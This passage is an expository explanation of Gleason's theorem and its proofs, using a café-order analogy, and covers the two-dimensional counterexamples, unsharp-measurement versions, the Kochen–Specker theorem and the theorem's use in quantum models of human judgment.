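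Even in a larger space, the trace formula doesn't follow if the theorist assigns probabilities only to yes/no questions. Each projector A then occurs in just one question, together with I − A, so the only constraint is that their probabilities add to 1, as in a plane. The rule that gives coffee 16/41 and "not coffee" 25/41 is consistent as long as nobody asks a question with three answers. Additivity constrains the probabilities further only when a question has at least three answers, because it compares "A or B" with A and B separately while another answer remains possible. Wright and Weigert find that unsharp questions, a common remedy for the two-dimensional case, are also not enough if they have only two answers. A psychologist who asks only yes/no questions can therefore appeal to Gleason's theorem only by assuming how people would answer finer questions.

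The trace formula also holds on a plane inside a larger space. Zhang notes that a frame function remains a frame function on any subspace, although its total may be smaller. For the undecided customer, the probabilities of any two perpendicular rays in the plane of drinks add up to 8/9. With coffee at 0° and tea at 90°, the probability of the ray at angle θ is (8/9) cos²(θ − 45°), which gives 4/9 for coffee and 8/9 for "here". If ½[1 + cos 6(θ − 45°)] replaced the squared cosine, the total would still be 1 in every basis that contains "nothing". By Gleason's theorem, however, the total would differ from 1 in some other basis, whatever probabilities the rays outside the plane had.

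A modeller can therefore treat "hot or cold" as the whole space, where the theorem does not apply, or as part of a larger space that includes "nothing", where it does. The larger space can be used even if no customer ever says "nothing", but the modeller must then assume that the rays between "hot" and "nothing" also stand for answers with consistent probabilities.

A larger space does not rule out alternatives to the trace formula if too many of its rays stand for no answer. In *An Unentangled Gleason's Theorem*, Wallach (2000) considers systems with several parts and allows only rays that combine one answer for each part, which physicists call unentangled. The trace formula is still the only possibility if every part has at least three dimensions, but other rules are possible if even one part has two.

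Such a rule is easy to construct with two planes. One plane can represent "hot or cold" and the other "window seat or bar", with probabilities given by (1 + cos 6θ)/2 in each. A combined answer, such as "hot and window", gets the product of its two probabilities. Every basis of combined rays splits one topic into two answers, then splits the other topic under each answer, possibly at different angles, so the products always add up to 1. The rule does not follow the trace formula, even though the space has four dimensions. To exclude it, the modeller must also assign probabilities to entangled rays, such as the one halfway between "hot and window" and "cold and bar", and say what question a person would be answering by choosing one.

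## Why do three dimensions force the trace formula?

In three dimensions, any two rays lie in a common plane, and the ray perpendicular to that plane is perpendicular to both of them. A plane through the centre of the unit sphere cuts it in a great circle, like the equator or a meridian. Suppose x and y are perpendicular unit vectors on a great circle, and so are x′ and y′. Both pairs form a basis with the same third ray, so a frame function f must satisfy

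f(x) + f(y) = f(x′) + f(y′).

This is the great-circle rule. On a single circle it is no stronger than the condition in a plane, which allows infinitely many choices of f. But every point of the sphere lies on infinitely many great circles, and f must satisfy the rule on all of them at once.

### A customer who is certain of coffee

The effect is easiest to see for a customer who is certain of one answer, such as coffee. If the coffee ray points to the north pole of the sphere and has probability 1, then every ray on the equator has probability 0, because it is perpendicular to the coffee ray.

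Now take any ray s between the pole and the equator. One of the great circles through s has s as its northernmost point. That circle crosses the equator 90° away from s, at a ray e with f(e) = 0. If t is any other ray on the circle and t′ is the ray on it perpendicular to t, the great-circle rule gives

f(s) = f(t) + f(t′).

Since f(t′) cannot be negative, f(t) is at most f(s). Moving down such a circle, a step called a great-circle descent, never raises the probability.

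By Piron's lemma, a series of descents can lead from s to any ray further from the pole. To see why, project the northern hemisphere from the centre of the sphere onto a flat sheet touching it at the pole. Great circles become straight lines, and circles of latitude become circles around the pole. A descent from s becomes a walk along the line through s at right angles to the direction of the pole. If the walk changes our bearing from the pole by an angle δ, it multiplies our distance from the pole by 1/cos δ, so small turns add very little distance. Going halfway round the pole in 180 turns of 1° multiplies the distance by only 1.028, which takes us from a ray 45° from the pole to one 45.8° from it on the opposite side. If the target is further out, we can add the remaining distance by turning through a suitable angle and back again.

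In three dimensions, if a customer is certain to choose coffee, a ray nearer to the coffee ray is always at least as probable as one further away, whichever side each lies on. In a plane, the same customer could give the ray 45° to one side a probability of 0.9 and the ray 45° to the other side 0.1. In three dimensions, the rays in between rule this out.

We can now calculate the exact probabilities. Let c be the squared cosine of a ray's angle to coffee. By Pythagoras' theorem, the three values of c in any basis add up to 1. If the probability depends only on c, as F(c), then F(a) + F(b) + F(1 − a − b) = 1 for any values a and b that add up to at most 1, and F(0) = 0. Hence F(a) + F(b) = F(a + b). The previous section showed that the only such function that never decreases and has F(1) = 1 is F(c) = c, which is the trace formula.

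Two rays at the same angle from coffee might still have different probabilities. The ranges of probabilities at different angles can overlap only at an end point, and they all lie between 0 and 1, so at most countably many angles can have more than one probability. The calculation uses the other angles. Probabilities at the exceptional angles are then squeezed between those at nearby angles that already follow the formula, so they must follow it too.

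In 1985, Roger Cooke, Michael Keane and William Moran built an elementary proof of Gleason's theorem on this special case. It is elementary in that it uses no theory of rotation groups, but it is still intricate. *Gleasons sats*, a Swedish account from the University of Gothenburg, follows their proof but repairs an oversight in the proof of Piron's lemma and replaces a faulty argument about the largest and smallest values of a frame function.

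Most customers are not certain of anything, so the general theorem needs further proof. David (2012), in *A short introduction to the quantum formalism[s]*, divides Gleason's original proof into three stages. Gleason first proved the theorem for continuous frame functions in real three-dimensional space, then proved that every bounded frame function there is continuous, and then extended the result to higher-dimensional and complex spaces.

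### Continuous frame functions

The first stage splits a function on the sphere into simple waves, much as a musical note can be split into pure tones. On a circle, any continuous function can be built from the waves cos nθ and sin nθ, with n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The corresponding waves on a sphere are the spherical harmonics. A harmonic of degree l is a polynomial in x, y and z whose terms all have degree l and whose second derivatives in the three directions add up to zero. The harmonics of degree 0 are the constants, and those of degree 1 are combinations of x, y and z. Degree 2 has five independent harmonics: xy, yz, zx, x² − y² and 2z² − x² − y². In general, degree l has 2l + 1 independent harmonics.

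Rotating a harmonic gives another harmonic of the same degree. Starting from any nonzero harmonic of degree l, we can get every other harmonic of that degree by adding multiples of its rotated copies.

Rotating a frame function also gives a frame function, because rotations turn bases into bases. Sums, multiples and averages of frame functions are frame functions too. The degree-l part of a continuous function is a weighted average of its rotated copies, so each part of a continuous frame function is a frame function. If the degree-l part is not zero, then by the second fact every harmonic of degree l is a frame function.

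We therefore need to test only one harmonic of each degree to find out which degrees are possible. The simplest is P_l(cos θ), where P_l is the Legendre polynomial of degree l and θ is the angle from a chosen pole. It equals 1 at the pole and P_l(0) everywhere on the equator, so its values on a basis consisting of the pole and two equatorial rays add up to 1 + 2P_l(0).

For any degree above 0, this total must be zero. The total is the same for every basis, so it equals the average over all bases, which is three times the average of the harmonic over the sphere. That average is zero for every harmonic except the constants. The condition is therefore

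1 + 2P_l(0) = 0.

| Degree l | P_l(x) | Value on the equator | Total over the basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (3x² − 1)/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | (5x³ − 3x)/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (35x⁴ − 30x² + 3)/8 | 3/8 | 7/4 |
| 6 | (231x⁶ − 315x⁴ + 105x² − 5)/16 | −5/16 | 3/8 |

Only degree 2 passes. Odd degrees always give a sum of 1, because their polynomials are zero at 0. For even degrees from 2 up, the value on the equator alternates in sign and shrinks in magnitude (1/2, 3/8, 5/16, 35/128 and so on), so it never reaches −1/2 again.

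A continuous frame function is therefore a constant k plus a harmonic of degree 2. Every harmonic of degree 2 has the form xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix with trace 0. On unit vectors, k equals xᵀ(kI)x, so f(x) = xᵀρx with ρ = kI + A. If the values of f add up to 1 over each basis, k is 1/3.

The undecided customer from the first section chooses coffee, tea and "nothing" with probabilities 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. The degree-2 part contributes 1/9, 1/9 and −2/9 to these probabilities. In the place question, it contributes 5/9 for "here", −1/3 for "away" and −2/9 for "nothing". The contributions to the answers of a question always add up to zero, so the degree-2 part shifts probability among the answers, starting from an even share of 1/3 each.

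The same test shows why the theorem fails in two dimensions. On a circle, a basis is two rays 90° apart, so the wave cos nθ passes if 1 + cos(n × 90°) = 0. That holds for n = 2, but also for n = 6, 10, 14 and so on, which give the counterexamples from the previous section. On the Bloch sphere, where perpendicular rays are opposite points, the condition is 1 + P_l(−1) = 0, and every odd degree passes. The theorem holds in three dimensions because only one degree meets the condition that a basis imposes there.

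Moretti and Pastorello carry out this calculation directly in complex spaces of every finite dimension from three up. Their harmonics have two degrees, one for the coordinates and one for their complex conjugates, and apart from the constants only the harmonics of degree 1 in both pass the test. They assume only that f is measurable, which roughly means regular enough to have averages, and that the average of its squared size is finite. They do not assume that f is bounded or continuous, and its continuity follows from the proof. Probabilities always have a finite average squared size, and nobody can write down an explicit function that is not measurable, so the result covers any formula that a modeller might realistically propose for a complex space.

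### Why probabilities cannot jump

The hard part for Gleason was excluding functions that nobody can write down. Frame functions built from a Hamel basis are wildly discontinuous, yet their values have the same total over every orthonormal basis, so the proof has to use non-negativity to rule them out.

The argument uses the great-circle rule partly to spread regularity from one part of the sphere to the rest. Suppose f varies by at most α within some patch around a ray u, and let v be perpendicular to u. Take two rays v₁ and v₂ extremely close to v, and a third ray w a little further from v in the direction of u. On the great circle through v₁ and w, the rays perpendicular to v₁ and to w both lie in the patch around u. By the great-circle rule, f(v₁) and f(w) differ by the same amount as the values of f at those two rays, which is at most α. The same holds for v₂ and w, so f(v₁) and f(v₂)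 differ by at most 2α.

Every ray is perpendicular to some ray that is itself perpendicular to u, so applying the step twice shows that every ray has a neighbourhood in which f varies by at most 4α. To prove that f is continuous, it is therefore enough to find, for any small positive number, a patch of the sphere in which f varies by less than that number.

The search starts at a ray where f is close to its greatest lower bound, which exists because f is never negative. Subtracting this bound from every value leaves a non-negative frame function, which we still call f, whose values come as close to 0 as we like. Let W be its total over a basis. For a small ε > 0, we choose a ray p with f(p) < ε and make p the north pole.

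The values of f on the equator may still be irregular. Gleason smoothed them out by adding a copy of f that he had rotated by a quarter turn around the pole. If x* is the ray that x reaches after the quarter turn, the new function is

g(x) = f(x) + f(x*).

The function g is a non-negative frame function with total 2W. When x is on the equator, x, x* and p form a basis, so g(x) = W − f(p) everywhere on the equator. At the pole p, g(p) = 2f(p), which is less than 2ε.

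The function g is never much larger than its value on the equator, W − f(p). Every ray x is perpendicular to some ray e on the equator, and the two belong to a basis with a third ray z, so g(x) = 2W − g(e) − g(z). Since g(z) is not negative, g(x) is at most 2W − (W − f(p)) = W + f(p). This bound exceeds the value on the equator by 2f(p), which is less than 2ε.

Great-circle descent now works approximately. Suppose s is the northernmost point of a great circle, e is the point where the circle meets the equator, and t and t′ are perpendicular rays on it. Then g(s) + g(e) = g(t) + g(t′), and g(t′) is less than g(e) + 2ε. It follows that

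g(s) < g(t) + 2ε.

A descent can raise g by any amount but cannot lower it by 2ε or more, so two descents cannot lower it by 4ε or more.

Let β be the greatest lower bound of g over the northern hemisphere, excluding the pole, and choose a ray q there with g(q) < β + ε. If two descents lead from s to q, then g(s) lies between β and β + 5ε. The rays from which two descents lead to q fill a patch of the hemisphere, because the two turns can be chosen independently. So g varies by less than 5ε in that patch.

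The spreading step now shows that every ray has a neighbourhood in which g varies by less than 20ε. Since g is below 2ε at the pole p, it is below 22ε close to p. Since f(x*) is not negative, f is never larger than g, so f also lies between 0 and 22ε close to p. Applying the spreading step again, this time to f, shows that every ray has a neighbourhood in which f varies by less than 88ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, f is continuous everywhere.

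The argument uses non-negativity to get a lowest value to start from, to keep g from rising far above the equator, and to keep f below g. A Hamel-basis function has no lowest value, so the search for p cannot begin.

Montina and Wolf (2022), in *Generalized Gleason theorem and finite amount of information for the context*, found a much simpler proof that replaces non-negativity with the assumption that the probabilities have derivatives, in a broad sense that allows some jumps. It also needs additivity and noncontextuality only for questions that differ slightly from one another. The result is almost the same, except that each answer may have its own constant added to the trace formula. In the café, suppose the modeller considers only bases within a few degrees of the drink question, so that each has a coffee-like, a tea-like and a nothing-like ray. If coffee comes first on the menu, a customer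 could favour it for that reason by adding 0.05 to the probability of every coffee-like ray and taking 0.05 from every nothing-like ray, provided that no probability becomes negative. The probabilities in each basis would still add up to 1. This bias becomes impossible once the modeller includes bases that gradually turn the coffee ray into the "nothing" ray, because a single ray would then need two different constants.

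Continuity also allows an elementary end to the proof, without spherical harmonics. Because f is continuous, it reaches its largest value somewhere on the sphere, at a point which we can take as the pole. After the quarter-turn trick, g has its smallest value all along the equator. Subtracting that value leaves a function that is zero on the equator and never negative, as for the customer who was certain of coffee, so g follows the trace formula. Cooke, Keane and Moran then recovered f from the functions obtained this way around different poles.

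The calculation for the certain customer relied on Cauchy's functional equation, F(a) + F(b) = F(a + b). *Gleason-type Theorems from Cauchy's Functional Equation* (2019) uses this equation to derive a version of the theorem for unsharp questions. The paper's attempt to find a new proof of Gleason's original theorem in the same way did not succeed, and whether such a proof exists remained an open question. The difficulty is that Cauchy's equation concerns numbers on a line, while projectors allow additions only between perpendicular answers. The calculation for the certain customer could use the equation only after descent had reduced the sphere to a line.

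### From three dimensions to any number

The last stage is mostly algebra. Suppose a café's questions need a real space of five dimensions. The function f is still a frame function on any three-dimensional subspace, because its total over a basis of the subspace is 1 minus the fixed total for the remaining two dimensions. The first two stages therefore give a symmetric matrix for every three-dimensional subspace, and we need to show that these matrices are all parts of a single five-by-five matrix.

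To do this, extend f from unit vectors to vectors of any length by setting f(v) = |v|² f(v/|v|), and define

B(x, y) = ¼[f(x + y) − f(x − y)].

If f(x) = xᵀρx, then B(x, y) = xᵀρy. Conversely, f comes from a matrix if B is linear in each of its two vectors, which mainly requires that B(x + x′, y) = B(x, y) + B(x′, y). This equation involves only three vectors, which always lie in some three-dimensional subspace, and we already know that it holds there. So it holds everywhere, and f comes from a single matrix.

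The argument needs another step in complex spaces. Real combinations of three perpendicular unit vectors form a real three-dimensional slice of the complex space, and the first two stages apply to each slice. Any two rays lie in a common slice, because multiplying a vector by a complex number of size 1 does not change its ray, and we can choose the number to make the inner product of the two vectors real.

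Now consider a complex plane inside the space, and let x be the unit vector in it for which f is largest. (There is one, because f is a quadratic function with values between 0 and 1 on every slice, which limits how fast it can change and makes it continuous.) Let y be the perpendicular unit vector. Every ray in the plane has the form x cos t + λy sin t. For each λ these rays lie in one slice, so

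f = f(x) cos² t + f(y) sin² t + 2k sin t cos t,

where k might depend on λ. The slope at t = 0 is 2k. It must be zero, because f has its largest value there. So k is zero for every λ, and f follows the trace formula on the whole complex plane.

This step works only because the plane lies in a larger space. A two-dimensional complex space has no three-dimensional slices, so f need not be quadratic.

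It remains to combine the planes. On each of them f satisfies the parallelogram law,

f(x + y) + f(x − y) = 2f(x) + 2f(y),

and since the law involves only two vectors, it holds throughout the space. By a theorem of Pascual Jordan and John von Neumann, a function that satisfies this law and grows with the square of a vector's length comes from a matrix. That matrix is ρ. Its trace is 1 because f adds up to 1 over a basis, and it has no negative eigenvalues because each eigenvalue is the probability of a ray. In infinitely many dimensions, a theorem by Frigyes Riesz supplies the operator.

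### Constructive and computer-checked proofs

Gleason's proof relies on the existence of certain things, such as a ray p with f(p) < ε, without showing how to find them. Constructive mathematics does not accept such steps. Geoffrey Hellman argued in 1993 that Gleason's theorem has no constructive proof, and Helen Billinge replied in 1997 with a different formulation. Fred Richman and Douglas Bridges settled the matter in 1999 by giving a constructive statement and proof. They follow Gleason's outline up to the end of the real three-dimensional case, where they adapt parts of Cooke, Keane and Moran's argument instead of using the theory of rotation groups.

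*Generalizations of Kochen and Specker's Theorem and the Effectiveness of Gleason's Theorem* contains a much shorter argument that if the theorem is true, it must have an effective proof. It also points out that the continuity stage of the proof applies the basis rule only a finite number of times. In the argument above, fixing ε fixes how many bases are needed to compare two nearby rays. This is why approximate versions of the theorem are possible for finite sets of questions. The claim that a continuous frame function reaches its largest and smallest values is the step that does not reduce to finitely many bases.

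A computer has also checked the theorem. Morrison, in *Gleason's theorem (finite-dimensional)*, stated the projector version as a challenge problem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The problem covers complex spaces of every finite dimension from three up. A companion problem, *Gleason's theorem (separable Hilbert space)*, also covers infinite dimensions, but its formal conclusion omits the requirement that the operator has trace 1. Nobody had solved either problem in May 2026. By 23 November, Lean's public leaderboard credited Axiom Math's AI system, Axiom Prover, with solving both.

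Printed proofs of Gleason's theorem have needed repairs, but a psychologist who cites the theorem has no reason to doubt the mathematics. Any dispute must be about whether people's answers meet its assumptions.

### No rule of certainties

Because the probabilities cannot jump, no customer in three or more dimensions can have a definite answer to every question. John Bell published this conclusion in 1966. Kochen and Specker's 1967 proof does not use Gleason's theorem and needs only 117 rays in three dimensions. The result is now called the Kochen–Specker theorem. Marzlin and Landry (2014) explain in *On the connection between the theorems of Gleason and of Kochen and Specker* that both theorems can be derived from the same kind of linear equations for the values of a function on the sphere. Gleason's theorem requires the equations for the whole sphere, but the Kochen–Specker theorem needs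 them for only a finite number of points.

In *A geometric proof of the Kochen-Specker no-go theorem*, Gill and Keane (1996) use great-circle descent to show why. Suppose every ray has the value 0 or 1 and each basis contains exactly one 1. Put a ray with the value 1 at the pole, so every ray on the equator has the value 0. Now take a basis whose three rays are equally far from the pole, so the squared cosine of each ray's angle from the pole is 1/3. One of these rays, a, has the value 1. Next take a basis whose squared cosines are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Its first two rays are nearer to the pole than a, so descents lead from each of them to a. Descent never raises the value, so both rays must have the value 1, which contradicts the assumption that each basis contains exactly one 1.

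For each of the two rays, 35 descents are enough even if a is on the opposite side of the pole, and each descent involves only a few rays. One of the three rays in any starting basis must have the value 1, but we do not know which in advance, so we use three rotated copies of the construction, one for each ray. The total number of rays is finite, though far larger than necessary.

The theorem's assumptions rule out certainties, and they also rule out rounding the probability of every ray to a whole percentage. *On Gleason's Theorem without Gleason* proves, without using Gleason's theorem, that only one probability rule in a space of n dimensions takes only finitely or countably many values. That rule gives an answer with projector A the probability (dimension of A)/n, so every ray gets 1/n. A customer who judged every ray in the three-dimensional café in whole percentages would therefore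 have to give each ray exactly 33⅓%, which is not a whole percentage. Such rounding may still go unnoticed in a survey that asks only a few questions.

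## Can the two-dimensional case be repaired?

In two dimensions, the trace formula is not the only possible probability rule, because each ray belongs to only one question. To exclude the other rules, a theorem must cover questions that share answers, as they do in higher dimensions. Most repairs achieve this by admitting questions with blurred answers.

### Unsharp questions

Suppose a waiter asks "Hot or cold?" and writes down the wrong answer one time in ten. If the customer is certain of hot, the slip says "hot" with probability 0.9. If the customer is certain of cold, it says "hot" with probability 0.1. With H as the projector for hot and C as the projector for cold, the matrix for "the slip says hot" is

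E = 0.9H + 0.1C,

and tr(ρE) is its probability in any state. *Towards quantum mechanics from a theory of experiments* reads such matrices in the same way: each weight is the probability of the observed report, given the true answer.

An effect is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1. Projectors are the effects whose eigenvalues are all exactly 0 or 1. An unsharp question, which physicists call a positive-operator-valued measure (POVM), is a list of effects that add up to the identity matrix I. It can have more answers than the space has dimensions. For example, if a customer shrugs one time in five, whatever the drink, "Hot or cold?" has three answers in a two-dimensional space, with effects 0.8H, 0.8C and 0.2I.

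In a plane, H appears in only one sharp question, but the effect ½H appears in infinitely many unsharp ones, because the remainder I − ½H can be split in infinitely many ways.

### Busch's proof

Busch (2003), in *Quantum states and generalized observables*, assigned every effect E a number v(E) between 0 and 1, with v(I) = 1. He required v(E + F) = v(E) + v(F) whenever E and F can occur together in one question, meaning that E + F is also an effect, and likewise for longer sums. The trace formula then follows in every dimension, including two.

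First, cut E into n equal parts. Additivity gives v(E) = n·v(E/n), and putting m of the parts back together gives

v((m/n)E) = (m/n)·v(E).

So v respects multiplication by any fraction between 0 and 1.

The next step covers irrational factors, and it needs non-negativity. If F − E has no negative eigenvalues, then v(F) = v(E) + v(F − E) ≥ v(E), so a larger effect never has a smaller probability. Since 1/√2 lies between 0.707 and 0.708, v(E/√2) lies between 0.707·v(E) and 0.708·v(E). Taking closer fractions on both sides gives v(E/√2) = v(E)/√2. This excludes the Hamel-basis functions.

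Busch then extended v from effects to all symmetric matrices. Every matrix without negative eigenvalues is a multiple of some effect, and every symmetric matrix is the difference of two such matrices. The extended v is linear, and its values do not depend on how we write the matrix.

Every real symmetric 2×2 matrix is a linear combination of H, C and the matrix S with zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. Since v is linear, v(H), v(C) and v(S) determine it. If ρ is the symmetric matrix with diagonal entries v(H) and v(C) and off-diagonal entries ½v(S), then v(A) = tr(ρA) for every symmetric A. As in Gleason's theorem, ρ is a density operator because v is never negative and v(I) = 1.

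The proof takes about a page and uses neither great circles nor a third dimension. Busch credited the result to Sławek Bugajski, who had envisaged it in unpublished notes in the 1970s. An early version of Busch's paper set out to revive von Neumann's 1932 argument. Busch's assumption is easier to defend than von Neumann's because it requires additivity only when E and F are possible answers to a single question. It doesn't apply directly to the projectors for "coffee" and "here", whose sum has an eigenvalue above 1, but it applies to half of each projector, and doubling then gives von Neumann's additivity.

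Caves, Fuchs and colleagues (2003) gave a parallel proof in *Gleason-Type Derivations of the Quantum Probability Rule for Generalized Measurements*. They obtained additivity by comparing two questions, one with effects E, F and G and a coarser one with effects E + F and G. In the café example, E and F are coffee and tea, E + F is "some drink", and G is "nothing". For irrational factors they offered an alternative argument from continuity. If N copies of a small effect sum to at most I, each copy has a probability of at most 1/N, so the probability shrinks to 0 with the effect.

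### How many questions are needed?

Busch used every unsharp question, but Wright and Weigert need only those that someone can carry out by choosing at random among sharp questions. These include every two-answer unsharp question. For example, we can reproduce the waiter who errs one time in ten by asking "Hot or cold?" with probability 0.8, writing "hot" without asking with probability 0.1, and writing "cold" without asking with probability 0.1.

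Their proof compares two pairs of questions. In the first pair, the waiter asks a yes/no question with effects E and I − E, then a version in which he tosses a coin after each "yes" to decide whether to write A or B. The second version has effects E/2, E/2 and I − E. The "no" answer has the same effect in both, so E/2 has half the probability of E. In the second pair, the waiter tosses the coin first to choose between a question with effect E and one with effect F. If he writes A for a "yes" to one and B for a "yes" to the other, the effects are E/2, F/2 and a remainder. If he writes "yes" for either, the effects are ½(E + F) and the same remainder. So the probability of ½(E + F) is the sum of the probabilities of E/2 and F/2. Together the two results give Busch's additivity.

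The third answer is essential because each effect, like each answer to a sharp yes/no question, belongs to only one two-answer question. The rule "certain or coin toss" therefore extends to effects, giving probability 1 to H and I, 0 to C and the zero matrix, and ½ to every other effect. The probabilities then add up to 1 for every two-answer question, but not for every three-answer question. Let L be the projector for "large" in the question "Large or small?", with its ray at 45° to hot. The effects ½H, ½L and I − ½H − ½L each get ½, so the total is 1.5.

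However, only some types of question with three or more answers single out the trace formula. Caves and colleagues studied the trine, a question with three rays at 60° to one another in a plane, each projector weighted by ⅔. In a complex two-dimensional space, trines in all orientations single out the trace formula, provided that probabilities vary continuously. They rule out Hall's cubic rule because, if the state lies on one of the rays, the three probabilities, weighted by ⅔, add up to 1.25. Questions with four answers arranged as a regular tetrahedron on the Bloch sphere allow other rules. With only real coordinates, even trines are not enough, because a small added term proportional to cos 4θ cancels over the three rays. Wright and Weigert do not know whether their own set of questions is the smallest that works without assuming continuity.

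### A version with bets

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2016), in *A Gleason-type theorem for any dimension based on a gambling formulation*, keep to sharp questions and add conditions on betting. A bet is a symmetric matrix G. A bookmaker chooses a question, and if the answer is the ray x, the bettor receives xᵀGx, which may be negative. The bettor must accept every bet that can only gain, refuse every bet that can only lose, and accept any positive multiple of an acceptable bet and the sum of any two. The paper calls this behaviour coherent, and the probabilities that lead to it are exactly those of the trace formula, in any dimension.

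Their example of an incoherent bettor has a definite answer to every question in two dimensions. In the café, suppose a customer follows the hemisphere rule centred on hot, and so is certain of every ray within 45° of hot. Bet G pays 1 for "sweet", at 30°, and costs 4 for "plain". Bet K pays 1 for "spicy", at −30°, and costs 4 for "mild". The customer is certain of both sweet and spicy, so each bet seems worth 1. But the matrix G + K has eigenvalues −½ and −5½, so if the bookmaker asks "Hot or cold?", the customer loses ½ on "hot" and 5½ on "cold". Every other question also brings a loss.

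The argument depends on the condition on sums, which applies even when G and K concern incompatible questions. Suppose G is worth g to the bettor and K is worth k. The bettor accepts G at any price below g and K at any price below k, and so must accept both together at any price below g + k. Applying the same argument to −G and −K shows that G + K is worth exactly g + k. This is von Neumann's additivity, stated for bets. The payoffs also depend on the geometry. If the bookmaker asks "Hot or cold?", a bet of 1 on "sweet" pays the squared cosine of the angle between "sweet" and the answer given. Someone who doubts that the trace formula describes the customer may doubt that this is the right payoff.

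### The price of the repairs

Busch's theorem assumes noncontextuality for effects, so the probability of an answer may depend only on its matrix and not on how the questioner produced it. Many different procedures share a matrix. Suppose one waiter tosses a coin, asks either "Hot or cold?" or "Large or small?", and ticks a box if the answer is "hot" or "large". Another always asks "Milky or black?", where the ray for milky lies at 22.5°, halfway between hot and large. He ticks the box for "milky" but gets it wrong in 14.6% of cases. With M as the projector for milky, both ticks have the effect

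½H + ½L = 0.854M + 0.146(I − M).

For a customer who is certain of hot, the rules discussed earlier give the following probabilities of a tick.

| Rule in the plane | Waiter who tosses a coin | Waiter who makes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trace formula | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Hall's cubic rule | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Fourth powers | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| (1 + cos 6θ)/2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Certain or coin toss | 0.75 | 0.50 |
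| Hemisphere | 1 or 0.50 | 0.85 |

Only the trace formula gives both waiters the same number. Wright and Weigert make the same point with two mixtures of sharp questions, for which one of these rules gives ¼ and ½. They acknowledge that treating such mixtures as the same is an extra assumption. The table contains no contradiction, because a customer who follows the cubic rule ticks the two boxes at different rates.

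Hall therefore objects that there is no prior reason to represent a random choice among questions by the average of their matrices, and that doing so immediately makes the probabilities linear, which is nearly the conclusion. He also thinks the usual reasons for using effects may be circular. One assumes that probabilities are linear in the projector of the state. The other treats an unsharp question as a sharp question about a larger system, which Gleason's original theorem already covers.

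Zhang calls Busch's additivity assumption much stronger than Gleason's and is suspicious of results based on effects because effects, unlike projectors, do not correspond to physical values of an isolated system. Caves and colleagues disagree. They acknowledge that noncontextuality is an assumption, but they see nothing in measurement practice that gives sharp questions special status, since real measurements are always somewhat fuzzy.

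Grudka and Kurzyński's *Is There Contextuality for a Single Qubit?* (2007) shows how one effect can stand for two different events. The questions "Is it raining in Poland?" and "Is it raining in the USA?" may have different answers, but without the country names both become "Is it raining?" They were criticizing a proof by Adán Cabello, simplified by Masahiro Nakamura, that nobody can assign fixed yes/no values to the effects of a two-dimensional system. Nakamura's version uses three sharp two-answer questions and, for each pair of them, a coin that decides which to ask. That gives three unsharp questions with four answers each, and each of the six effects belongs to two of them. Since the number of questions is odd, fixed values are impossible for the same reason as with the 18 rays in nine bases. Grudka and Kurzyński answer that each event includes the result of the coin toss. The effect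 ½H can mean "heads, then hot" in one question and "tails, then hot" in another, and these events need not have the same fixed value. Cabello's *Kochen-Specker theorem for a single qubit using positive operator-valued measures* counts additional systems such as the coin as part of the apparatus.

This objection does not apply to Busch's probabilities, since both events have the same probability when the coin is fair. Spekkens (2013), in *The status of determinism in proofs of the impossibility*, rejects fixed 0-or-1 values for unsharp measurements but keeps noncontextual probabilities, provided that the two procedures give the same statistics for every way of preparing the system. Physicists can use quantum theory to determine which procedures meet this condition, but a psychologist has to find out whether the two waiters would tick their boxes equally often for every group of customers.

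Fiorentino and Weigert avoid effects. They argue that a sharp answer has a clearer meaning because it corresponds to a property that the system either has or lacks. Their theorem requires that the probabilities in a plane could come from a larger system containing that plane. In the four-dimensional space that combines "hot or cold" with "window or bar", for example, Gleason's theorem supplies a density operator, and summing over the seats gives a density operator for "hot or cold" alone. The argument also works with real coordinates, but it needs probabilities for entangled rays, which are hard to interpret as answers.

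### Noisy answers in psychology

Some models of judgment use a plane. Franco (2016), in *Towards a new quantum cognition model*, describes a two-dimensional version of the Linda task, with one ray for "feminist" and one for its denial, and higher-dimensional versions for people who have more time to think. He suggests that psychologists may need unsharp questions where categories overlap, as when someone looks for a book by topic. He mentions preliminary attempts to use such questions, but his own postulates use projectors.

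Noise alone does not justify the trace formula in such models. If a respondent says "hot" with probability p and the waiter errs one time in ten, the slip says "hot" with probability 0.1 + 0.8p by ordinary arithmetic, wherever p comes from. The theorem gains its force only from comparing procedures that share a matrix, and for the two waiters that comparison reduces to

½P(hot) + ½P(large) = 0.146 + 0.707·P(milky).

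This equation involves only sharp questions, so researchers can test it by asking three groups one question each, with no coin and no errors. In a plane, the equation is one of the tests of the trace formula, and if the corresponding equation holds for every pair of rays, the formula follows. A psychologist who cites Busch to justify the formula for a plane is therefore assuming something that needs the same evidence as the formula.

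Unsharp questions also describe only some kinds of noise. The waiter's error rate is the same for every customer. Suppose instead that customers sometimes say "hot" to get the decision over with, and do so more often the closer p is to ½. The probability of "hot" then no longer depends linearly on ρ, so no effect represents the answer. The modeller could add a ray for "undecided", but the space would then have three dimensions, where Gleason's own theorem applies.

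## How do models of human choice use the theorem?

Many researchers who build quantum models of choice cite Gleason's theorem to justify squaring lengths to get probabilities. In 2013 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed an article on quantum probability by the psychologists Emmanuel Pothos and Jerome Busemeyer, along with comments by other researchers. In one comment, Blutner and beim Graben (2013) claimed that cognitive tests themselves have the structure that the theorem requires, which makes quantum probabilities a "conceptual necessity". Pothos and Busemeyer (2013) made a more limited claim in their reply to the comments, *Quantum principles in psychology*, which said that the theorem establishes the need to compute probabilities from squared projections.

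Busemeyer and Bruza introduce the theorem with the example of a juror who must choose between first-degree murder, second-degree murder and innocence. Three perpendicular rays represent the verdicts, and the plane containing the first two represents murder of either degree. If we represent events by subspaces instead of sets, and want their probabilities to be additive, we must be able to compute them all from a single quantum state, by projecting it onto each subspace and squaring the length of the projection. Pothos and Busemeyer (2022), in *Quantum Cognition*, list the theorem as a commitment of the whole research programme, along with the Born rule, the Kochen–Specker theorem and Lüders' rule.

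### Squared lengths are a special case

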